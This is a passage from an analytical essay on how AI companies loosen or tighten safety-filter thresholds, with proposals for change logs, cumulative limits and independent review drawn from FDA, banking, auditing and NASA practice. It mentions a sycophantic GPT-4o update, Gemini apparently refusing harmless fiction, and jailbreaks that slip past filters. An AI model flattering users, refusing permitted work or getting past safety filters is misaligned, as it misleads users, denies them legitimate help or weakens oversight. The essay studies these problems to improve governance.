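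Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and then loosened its biology filter. It presented the biology change as an improvement to its safeguards, although reducing the safety margin clearly relaxed them. Its staff almost certainly knew what the filter was for, since the company had warned of catastrophe when it launched the broader version of the filter.

Google's reported tightening of Gemini is the least certain of these cases. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that an update in late August made the app refuse harmless fiction and treat a question about converting a document as a security risk. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". The app's rating in Google's store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. But the article appeared on an anonymous blog, relies on user complaints,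 and gives two dates for a critical report it cites, one of which is the day after the article was published.

If the complaints are accurate, Google turned away people who wanted help with a short story without telling them that anything had changed. Staff can lose sight of these users as easily as they can of victims. The two unannounced changes that Dai and colleagues detected in OpenAI's models, on Israel and on medication abortion, also increased refusals.

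This pattern may have a commercial reason. Users generally like looser filters and resent stricter ones, so a company has more to gain from announcing a relaxation. The public record is therefore a biased sample that over-represents relaxations somebody thought through and felt able to defend, compared with those made without thinking.

Deployers are even harder to observe. A business that builds a tutoring app on another company's model can loosen the app's safeguards by deleting a line from the system prompt. The press doesn't monitor its rules, and the business has little reason to publish them. The person who deletes the line may be a web developer who doesn't know what a missed harm is. If ethical fading is common anywhere in the industry, it could well be among deployers, but all the known cases come from large companies with specialist staff.

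### Objecting and losing

Staff who tune refusal thresholds may see the ethical problem clearly but lose the argument. This would explain nearly everything that people attribute to ethical fading. For example, an engineer might object in a meeting to loosening a filter, then log the change as "recalibrated" a week later. Reminding her about missed harms would be useless and rather insulting.

*It's about power*, a 2023 study by David Gray Widder and colleagues, drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews about software engineers' ethical concerns at work. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved, because they feared for their jobs or because the organization's incentives worked against them. Widder and colleagues concluded that helping people to spot ethical issues is not enough if they lack the power to act. But the people who respond to a study about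 ethical concerns will mostly be those who have some, so it can show that engineers who notice a problem often cannot get it resolved, but not how many never notice one.

The clearest recent example of staff seeing a danger is a June 2025 decision at OpenAI, though it concerned the threshold for reporting a user to the police rather than for refusing a request. An automated system flagged an account over violent content, and OpenAI banned the user. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police but did not do so. In February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

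News outlets summarizing the same *Wall Street Journal* report disagree on who made the decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, management decided against a referral. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes as if the employees themselves decided. Managers may have overruled staff who wanted to act, as the first account allows, or the staff weighed the matter and got it wrong, as the second implies. In both accounts, the staff still noticed the danger.

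In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the account did not meet the company's standard because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". She also stressed the privacy of the many people who use the product responsibly. This is a serious consideration, since a company that reported every violent conversation would refer many harmless users, such as novelists, to the police. The public also knows how this case ended but does not hear about the banned users who went on to hurt no one.

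By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time to a chatbot. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the same account, and promised that it would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence. Altman, the chief executive, apologized to the town in April. The premier of British Columbia, who had earlier asked for a national standard on when companies must alert the police, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

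For years, former employees have described losing arguments about safety. The Raines' lawyers cite several such accounts from around GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. They allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing, and quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team, resigned that month and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer, later recalled safety work that was "rushed and not very solid". Most of these accounts concern testing new models rather than adjusting filters.

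*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that researchers responsible for building safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had resigned within days of each other and publicly warned of the risks. In November, Axios published an article based on more than 20 interviews with people who knew about internal discussions at the two companies. According to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, staff accused management of putting the technological race ahead of safety, and some wanted to pause the training of new models.

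These accounts make it hard to believe that fading is widespread among safety researchers, but they are less informative about the staff who set refusal thresholds. The people Axios interviewed were mainly worried about powerful unreleased models and whether humans could keep control of them. Someone who worries about human extinction may still approve a looser fraud filter without thinking about the pensioner who loses her savings. Working on catastrophic risks all day might even make ordinary harms easier to overlook, though nobody seems to have tested this.

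Resignations also have the same selection problem as accident investigations, since an engineer who never notices a danger won't resign over it. A company could have ten people affected by ethical fading for each one who leaves in protest, and the public would hear only from the one who left. If the people who leave are the most likely to raise objections, their departure could make fading more common among those who remain. But many who stay have surely thought just as hard and reached a different view, so it would be unfair to treat staying as a symptom of fading.

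Lack of power and ethical fading can also occur together, in different people. An engineer may see that a change will let more harm through but be unable to stop it, while the executive who approves it considers only the launch date and a chart. Or the executive may see the harm too and accept it because a competitor is a month behind. Public statements fit the second case better, at least for the largest risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, yet Anthropic kept developing more powerful systems. Leaders who write essays about an ethical issue could hardly be unaware of it. They may well believe that slowing down would achieve nothing unless their competitors did the same, and they could be right.

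The GPT-4o update doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. Testers told the right people that the model's tone seemed odd, and the company overrode them. But the testers had not noticed a danger to users, so the objection the company overrode was not an ethical one.

### Why announcements are not enough

A company's public announcement that it has loosened a safeguard counts against ethical fading, because someone had to describe the change, expect criticism and give reasons. People don't usually write an essay defending a decision they see as routine tuning.

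But the person who writes the announcement may not be the person who set the threshold. An engineer could pick a cut-off because it hits a refusal target, and a policy specialist could work out the moral case for it three weeks later, when the company needs a blog post. The post would then be honest and thoughtful, but it would not show how the engineer made the decision. The three-phase model of decisions would predict something like this.

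Internal records could show when people first considered the harm. If the engineer first proposed the change by writing, "This will let some weapons questions through, but I think it's worth it," then the engineer was aware of the harm from the start. If people discussed only complaints and refusal rates in the early messages, and nobody mentioned harm until the communications team asked what to tell reporters, fading becomes a reasonable explanation. Records could also show that the engineer did object and somebody edited the objection out, as happened with the presentation at U.S. Bank. Outsiders might see the same announcement in all three cases.

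Barkett and colleagues have made the most sustained case that AI companies are drifting. They argue that the conditions behind earlier disasters are all present: commercial pressure, false reassurance from past success, information that fails to reach the people with authority, and weak outside oversight. But they concede that the public evidence can prove little, because "consistency is not proof". Resignations, revised safety policies and the gap between test scores and safety in use all fit their theory, but they say these also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They have a partial way to tell learning from normalization, which they have not applied.

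Barkett and colleagues also point to differences between AI and the industries they compare it with. Engineers could measure the burned part of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning sign. A new industry has few settled safety norms, so it can be hard to say what a company has departed from. AI companies also talk about these dangers much more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not protect an organization whose structure stays the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

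Barkett and colleagues claim that people undergoing this kind of drift cannot see it. This is especially hard to test because the theory predicts both sincere denial and silence from employees. Yet they also propose to use the testimony of former staff such as Leike and Saunders, several of whom describe standards eroding as one release after another passed without visible trouble. These people may have recognized the drift only after leaving, or they may have seen it all along and lacked the power to stop it, which would explain their experience better than the theory does. Barkett and colleagues would treat agreement between independent accounts as support for their theory, but accounts from people who worked together, read the same critics and left for similar reasons are not very independent.

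Even full access to a company's records might soon not be enough to tell whether staff have stopped thinking about harm. After the Raine lawsuit, any message in which an engineer weighs missed harms against refusals could be used as evidence in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff to stop writing such messages. A log that never mentions harm could then come from people who have forgotten about it, or from people who think about it constantly but have learned not to write it down.

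## Rules for recording and approving threshold changes

A company can keep harm visible in its log of threshold changes by rejecting any entry that doesn't estimate it. Before raising a filter's cut-off, an engineer would have to record how many more harms she expects the filter to miss, alongside how many wrongful refusals she expects the change to prevent. She could still call the change a "recalibration", but her estimate would show that it relaxed the filter. Lawyers may dislike such entries, but telling staff to leave a required field blank is harder than telling them to stop writing candid emails.

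This kind of record informs people who didn't have the figure, and it makes relabeling harder for anyone who already knew it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish something similar when they release a model, reporting results on harmful and harmless requests. They have announced changes between releases less consistently, as with Anthropic's revised biology filter and OpenAI's sycophantic update. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers would like to know which filter has just become easier to get past, but a company can keep the exact figures private and still require its staff to produce them.

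An engineer could game the record by quoting the low end of an uncertain estimate or by counting harms under a definition the team has just narrowed. The form should therefore require a range, and harm counts under both the old and new definitions. Someone also has to compare the estimate with what happened.

Researchers who run a clinical trial are supposed to register in advance which outcomes they will measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading journals published during six weeks of 2015 against its original plan. It found discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials, including 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new. All five journals had endorsed standards that forbid undeclared changes. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The team did not object when researchers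 changed their outcomes and said so. A threshold log could likewise let engineers revise a forecast as long as they leave the original visible.

### A limit on the total

Recording each change separately would not have stopped the team that lowered its ratio from 19 to 4 in fifteen small steps. To catch gradual change like this, reviewers have to compare each proposal with a fixed baseline as well as with the last setting.

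Medical device regulators in the United States already approve some AI changes in advance. Manufacturers want to keep retraining the AI in their devices, but a significant change would normally require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can instead submit a plan that lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. Departing from the plan will generally break the law. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same basic arrangement (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

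The 2024 edition recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one, and assessing the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. One of its invented examples is very close to threshold work. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The manufacturer may do so only if the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a preset margin of the original device's. If the original catches 95% and the margin is two percentage points, every retrained version must catch at least 93%. If the manufacturer instead measured the margin from the previous version each time, five updates could lower sensitivity to 85%.

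A filter team could set a similar limit on its implied cost ratio, which falls as the threshold rises. Suppose the baseline threshold is 0.05, which implies a ratio of 19. The team may approve its own changes until the ratio has fallen by 25%, to 14.25. Any change that takes the ratio lower goes to a full review by people outside the team. In this example, the scores are calibrated and the daily counts below are invented.

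| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Fewer wrongful refusals a day | 378 | 187 |
| More missed harms a day | 22 | 13 |
| Implied cost ratio afterwards | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| Fall from the previous setting | 17.5% | 15.2% |
| Fall from the baseline | 17.5% | 30.1% |
| Who approves it | The filter team | Full review |

Taken alone, the second change is milder than the first because it lets through fewer harmful requests and cuts the ratio by a smaller percentage. A reviewer who compared each change only with the previous setting would approve this one and all fifteen steps in the earlier example. With the fixed baseline, the team has to stop at about 0.065 and explain why it wants to go further. The full review may well approve 0.07.

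The limit applies to the ratio because the threshold that keeps the ratio at 19 can move when the product's users change or the team retrains the filter. After either event, the team has to recalculate the ratio from labeled requests, using the baseline definition of harm.

The easiest way to game a baseline is to move it. Suppose the full review approves 0.07 and makes 13.3 the new baseline. The team could then go to 0.09, where the ratio is 10.1, without another review. The ratio would have fallen 47% from the original 19 with only one full review. The FDA faces a similar problem, because once it clears a modified device in a new application, manufacturers can use that device as the comparison for later ones. Some resetting is sensible, since teams shouldn't have to justify every change against a filter from five years ago. But each record can still show the original 19, so that reviewers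 can see how far the ratio has fallen in total.

A fixed baseline necessarily catches small steps, but it is less clear whether one makes products safer. The FDA's predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are too new and too rare to settle the question. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Of those 43, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers did not test whether devices with a plan had fewer failures.

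### Deciding before the results arrive

A team that sees its test results before deciding what counts as a pass can easily choose criteria those results meet. Many scientists now address the same problem by preregistering their studies, which means publishing their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. Before testing a change, a filter team could likewise write down its reasons for the change and the results that would make it drop the change or reverse it after launch. This is mainly a defense against motivated reasoning, but having to name an unacceptable number of missed harms also makes the team think about those harms at least once.

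Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers did not register such trials in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all preregistered, only 2 did. In 12 of those 25, the researchers found a benefit on some other outcome, which they could perhaps have presented as the main result if they had not already named one. Other things also changed around 2000, and there may have been fewer good drugs left to find, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

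Results from other fields are less impressive. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones and found that the share of positive results was no lower in the preregistered studies, although their samples were larger. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them, the researchers had registered a different hypothesis or none at all.

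The amount of detail in a plan seems to matter. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from economics experiments. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They did find signs of less p-hacking where researchers had also written a detailed analysis plan. For a filter team, a plan such as "We will launch if the results look good" is therefore too vague to be much of a commitment.

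For the move from 0.05 to 0.06, a detailed plan could test the change on requests that the filter already blocks, so the test harms nobody. The team would label 400 requests with scores between 0.05 and 0.06. If the scores are right, about 22 will be harmful. The team would commit to dropping the change if it finds more than 26, because the change would then release fewer than about 14 harmless requests for each harmful one.

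This test will sometimes give the wrong answer. Even if the scores are accurate, the team will find more than 26 about one time in six and drop a reasonable change. If 8% of those requests are really harmful, the change should fail, but it will still pass about 15% of the time. If the team could draw a new sample after each failure, such a change would pass within five tries more than half the time. The plan therefore has to set the number of attempts too.

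*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that even without preregistration, public data and materials are enough for others to find relevant tests that a researcher left out. Inside a company, software could save every evaluation automatically, which is harder to game than a promise and takes no extra work. But a complete history of tests doesn't show which result the team would have accepted before testing, so it makes sense to preregister as well.

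Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer should commit to recording any failed test and abandoning the change, but it may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This exception is fair because tests can be faulty, but a team will look much harder for faults in a test it failed than in one it passed.

### Looking just below the cut-off

Random sampling rarely finds missed harms. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the filter at setting A let through about 989,000 requests, of which 50 were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 answered requests would usually contain none of them. Sampling requests that scored just below the threshold is much more productive. Once the threshold is at 0.06, about one in 18 of the requests that score between 0.05 and 0.06 should be harmful.

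The team could label 400 of these every week and compare the result with the 22 it expects. If it finds 40, the filter's scores understate the danger, and the team is accepting one missed harm for every 9 harmless requests it answers in that range, rather than the 15.7 recorded in its log. A similar sample from just above the cut-off would show whether the filter is blocking too many harmless requests.

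U.S. Bank found the problem by testing alerts from just below its threshold, but the people who disliked the results could cancel the tests. A filter team therefore shouldn't control its own sampling schedule.

US bank regulators recommend a broader version of the same practice. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. If the differences repeatedly exceed the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made.

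This guidance is advice, however, and supervisors will not criticize banks merely for ignoring it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the regulators, also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance does not cover generative AI, though the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use it. The guidance is a reasonable source of ideas for AI companies, but it contains no evidence that banks following it make fewer mistakes.

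Sampling near the cut-off misses any harmful request that scores far from it. A good jailbreak may score 0.001, so the company still needs testers who attack the filter. Labelers' standards can also drift, so each batch should include some old requests with known labels. Users may reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations, especially ones about their health, which is a reason to keep the samples small and remove names.

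### Hiding the current setting

Reviewers who know the current threshold are likely to treat it as normal and ask only whether the proposed step is too big. They also know which answer the team wants. A company could avoid both problems by showing reviewers three settings, such as 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, in random order without saying which is in use. They would see the expected missed harms and wrongful refusals for each setting, then choose the one they could best defend.

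If the reviewers choose 0.05 while the company is running 0.06, the company's last change might not be approved if it were considered afresh. The reviewers could equally choose 0.07, which would suggest that the filter is too strict. Once they have chosen, someone can tell them the current setting and ask whether the drawbacks of switching change their minds.

The closest evidence comes from registered reports, which a journal accepts or rejects before anyone knows the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and no lower for novelty or creativity. That is encouraging for the general idea of hiding information that could sway a reviewer. But this design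 hides the status quo from threshold reviewers, not the results of a study, and the case for doing so still rests on reasoning alone.

Whoever chooses the options can manipulate the result. An engineer who wants 0.07 could add 0.12 to the list to make 0.07 look moderate. Reviewers may also recognize the current setting if they see its refusal rate on a dashboard every morning, so people from another product would make better reviewers.

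### Exceptions that run out

A temporary exception can become permanent if nobody has to renew it, as happened in the earlier example of the filter that missed 6% of harmful requests. If that exception had expired after 30 days and the filter had automatically returned to a setting that met the old limit of 5%, anyone who wanted to keep 6% would have had to ask for it and give a reason.

Bank regulators accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before it has finished checking it. In that case, the Federal Reserve recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations and considering controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company could similarly limit a filter it hasn't finished checking to a small group of users until the exception expires.

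Emergency tightening should also have an expiry date. A team reacting to a newspaper story, as in the lock-picking example, may need to lower its threshold within an hour, without waiting for a review. But if the stricter setting has no end date, locked-out tenants could be refused help for years because nobody remembered to change it back.

Staff could get around an expiry date by repeatedly renewing the exception. NASA waived its launch constraint on the shuttle's seals for every flight, so each decision was formally a new one. To prevent this, a company could send any second renewal to full review and count the exception toward the cumulative limit. The shuttle's history illustrates the problem, but it can't show that an expiry date would have solved it.

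### Changes that no single record shows

A company can follow all these rules for each safeguard and still loosen its product too much. Suppose a harmful request has to get past a filter on the user's request, the model's refusal training and a filter on the model's answer. A different team looks after each safeguard, and each team may let its rate of missed harms rise by up to 25%. If all three rates rise by 20% and the safeguards fail independently, about 73% more harmful requests get through all three, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73.

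The teams that handle thresholds, policies and system prompts may never speak to each other, so they can split a large change across three logs without meaning to. A manager who wants to avoid a full review could easily do the same deliberately by making the three changes in different weeks, which would leave only a modest record in each log.

Banks face the same risk when several models depend on shared data or assumptions, and the Federal Reserve recommends assessing models both individually and together. For an AI product, the most direct check is to send the same harmful and harmless requests through the whole system before and after each change, and to apply the cumulative limit to the combined result. Staff would have to keep the test requests away from the people training the filters, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, or the filters will be tuned to those requests. They would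 also have to add new attacks from time to time and run the old system on those too, to keep the comparison with the baseline fair.

Such a test would not cover changes deployers make to their own system prompts. The Federal Reserve advises documenting, justifying and evaluating any customization of a model bought from a vendor. That would be a sensible minimum for deployers, though a small company with one web developer is unlikely to do it unless the company that built the model makes it easy.

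### What the rules cost

Reviews delay good changes as well as bad ones. In the worked example, the second change would each day spare 187 people a wrongful refusal and let through 13 more harmful requests. A three-week review would cause 3,927 wrongful refusals and prevent 273 missed harms. If a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the wait is worth it even if the reviewers contribute nothing. If it is only 4 times as bad, the delay does far more harm than good, and it hurts people who have already put up with an overly strict filter.

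Some of this delay is avoidable. A company can give reviewers a deadline, and a classifier that reduces both kinds of error shouldn't have to wait for a debate about values. A company can also agree on a series of changes in advance, as device manufacturers do with the FDA. When Anthropic launched its deliberately broad biology filter, for example, it could have specified which test results would justify each stage of loosening. Staff could then have loosened the filter as soon as those results came in.

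Habit is harder to deal with, because an engineer who makes ten changes a week will soon be copying last week's reasons into the form, much as the Army officers learned to "check the box". Software can fill in the numbers so that she only has to write the reason. A company could also skip the form for changes too small to matter on their own, as long as they still count toward the total. Each month, somebody could pick a few records at random and question her about them, since she will probably write more carefully if she expects questions.

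The cumulative limit could encourage the ethical fading it is meant to prevent if a team comes to see the 25% as an allowance, much as Tenbrunsel and Messick's participants seemed to see a small fine as the price of polluting. The first change in the worked example is well within the limit, but it still lets through 22 more harmful requests a day, and someone on the team should be able to explain why that is worth it.

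## Who should decide, and to whom they should answer

A careful change record achieves little if its only reader wants to launch as much as the engineer who wrote it. A company must also decide who reviews a change, who picks and pays the reviewer, and what happens when the reviewer objects. The best evidence on these questions comes from an experiment with factory pollution auditors in western India, in which researchers changed who some auditors worked for and kept the existing arrangement for the rest.

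### Auditors who made up the numbers

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure its air and water pollution. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but factories paid about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

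The system already had safeguards on paper. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new arrangement with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
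- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

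Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at factories still under the old arrangement. The figures for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) show how auditors there chose the numbers they reported.

| Share of particulate readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found on repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

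Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but 59% were over it on the repeat visits. A reading just under the limit passes without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. They were still not entirely honest, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

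Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that weren't paying them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is good evidence that rearranging work can change what the same people do, which anyone hoping to fix ethical fading by redesigning a company has to assume.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new arrangement were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extreme readings at the other factories account for some of this difference. It shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers think those readings were real. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues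 attribute this pattern to how the regulator behaved, which gave only the worst polluters much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

The four changes were made together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

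An AI company could copy most of this. It could pick the reviewer of each threshold change at random from a pool that no product team pays for, have someone else relabel a fifth of the requests the reviewer labeled, and reward reviewers for accuracy. But harm is harder to measure than soot. Two careful people may disagree about whether a question about poison is harmful, so relabeling would partly measure agreement with the second labeler. Accurate reports also need someone to act on them. Gujarat's worst factories cleaned up because a regulator was ready to punish them. At U.S. Bank, staff accurately reported what they were missing below the alert threshold, and the bank stopped the tests.

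### Auditors who believed the numbers

An auditor who invents a reading knows it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe something closer to ethical fading. They argue that most professionals with a conflict of interest are not knowingly corrupt. Pressure on them builds up gradually, and they slant their conclusions without noticing, which the paper calls moral seduction. (This is Don Moore, not the Moore who kept her tenant's deposit.)

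Moore and colleagues use American accounting as their case. Managers choose the firm that audits their company, and are more likely to switch firms after a critical report. Many auditors go on to work for their clients. By 1999 the big accounting firms earned 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, which they often sold to the companies they audited. Moore and colleagues argue that an auditor in that position will read an ambiguous figure the way the client would like. They also cite evidence that people are readier to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors only approve or reject. Most reviewers of threshold changes probably do the same, which is another reason to make them choose among several settings.

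Moore and colleagues suggest how this might escalate. In the first year, an auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding the problem together. They present this as a hypothesis, and it would be unwise to treat it as more, because experiments on gradual misconduct have held up badly.

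If they are right, companies should rotate their reviewers, because a newcomer has no past approvals to defend. Moore and colleagues complain that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed after Enron, made only the lead partner rotate, not the whole firm. But Gujarat already rotated whole firms every three years, and the false reports continued because each new auditor still depended on the factory for payment. Changing a filter's reviewer every year will achieve little if the same product head decides each reviewer's promotion. Rotation also wastes knowledge, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

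Laboratory evidence supports the claim that such bias can be sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's judgments shifted toward the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private conclusions were consistent with their public statements, so they apparently believed what they said. This suggests that bonuses for accuracy may work better against invented numbers than against slanted judgments, and that it is safer to remove a reviewer's stake in the launch than to pay the reviewer to ignore it.

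Evidence from real audits is thinner. Moore and colleagues concede that they have only indirect evidence that the fear of losing a client makes audits worse, and studies of consulting fees disagree with one another. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Their theory is also hard to test, because it predicts that investigators will find no incriminating memo, which is also what they would find at an honest firm. A company can act before this argument is settled, because ending the product team's control over a reviewer's pay and promotion should help whether the reviewer would otherwise have been biased deliberately or without realizing it.

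### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

Making people answer for their decisions often doesn't improve their judgment and sometimes makes it worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or amplifies it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that only carefully designed forms of accountability make people more self-critical. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they need to respect the person they will answer to without knowing that person's views. They also must not feel that they have to defend something they have already said or done.

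Each condition removes an easier alternative to thinking the decision through. Someone who knows what the boss wants can just agree, and someone who has already committed to a position will put their effort into defending it. Only a person who can't guess the reviewer's opinion has to work out what the objections might be. So an engineer who explains her new cut-off to the product head a week after he announced the launch date will probably argue for keeping that date. She might think harder if she knew, before choosing the cut-off, that the reviewer could be either a biosecurity specialist or a doctor frustrated by refusals.

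Real workplaces rarely meet these conditions. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always make them emphasize the most accurate information, and could instead push them toward what the people they answered to would find acceptable. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability reduces bias only if people know about it before the task and the bias comes from overlooking relevant information or not paying attention to how they are deciding. The second condition is encouraging because it resembles the view of ethical fading as a failure of attention.

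Some recent results are less encouraging. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) ran three experiments with 2,239 people and found that having to justify their moral judgments didn't reduce people's tendency to go easy on wrongdoers whose actions benefit them. The participants faced no outside scrutiny or consequences, however, so this form of accountability may have been too weak to matter.

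What people have to explain also matters. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for a client. Participants who expected to explain how they reached their decision made fewer choices that would profit themselves at the client's expense than those who expected to explain the result they were aiming for.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that when staff answer only for their process, it can become a ritual, with people putting their effort into looking rigorous. Staff who answer only for results can manipulate them. Tetlock and Mellers cite division managers at Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and who produced the increases by changing when they shipped goods and prepaid for services. A team that answers only for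 its refusal rate could do something similar by moving its strictest rules to another team's filter.

Filter teams may do better if they answer for both their process and the accuracy of their forecasts. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. Before changing a filter, a team could explain how it weighed wrongful refusals against harmful outputs let through, and forecast the effects. It could then compare that forecast with what happened.

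### The power to say no

Better thinking doesn't help if the person doing it can't stop a launch. Barkett and colleagues note that in the Challenger years, NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. In February 2003 NASA lost a second space shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts. The board that investigated recommended a separate technical authority to control the safety requirements and every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

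NASA eventually adopted a version of this, having engineering and safety officials report separately and directly to the agency's leadership. A program manager who wants to accept a risk to human safety needs their agreement and the consent of the people who would face the danger, such as the astronauts. Filter teams can't get that consent, since nobody knows who the next poisoning victim will be. But a company could appoint one person to argue for potential victims and another to argue for the people whose harmless requests the filter would refuse.

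NASA's new arrangement was tested in 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them. They put their objections in writing but didn't try to block the launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery came home safely. Although the two officials were overruled, the head of the agency had heard their objections. That was a great improvement on Challenger, when the most senior officials never heard about the objections engineers raised the night before launch.

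The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the new arrangement made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three. After Columbia, NASA also modified the fuel tank and started inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit, which could also explain any improvement.

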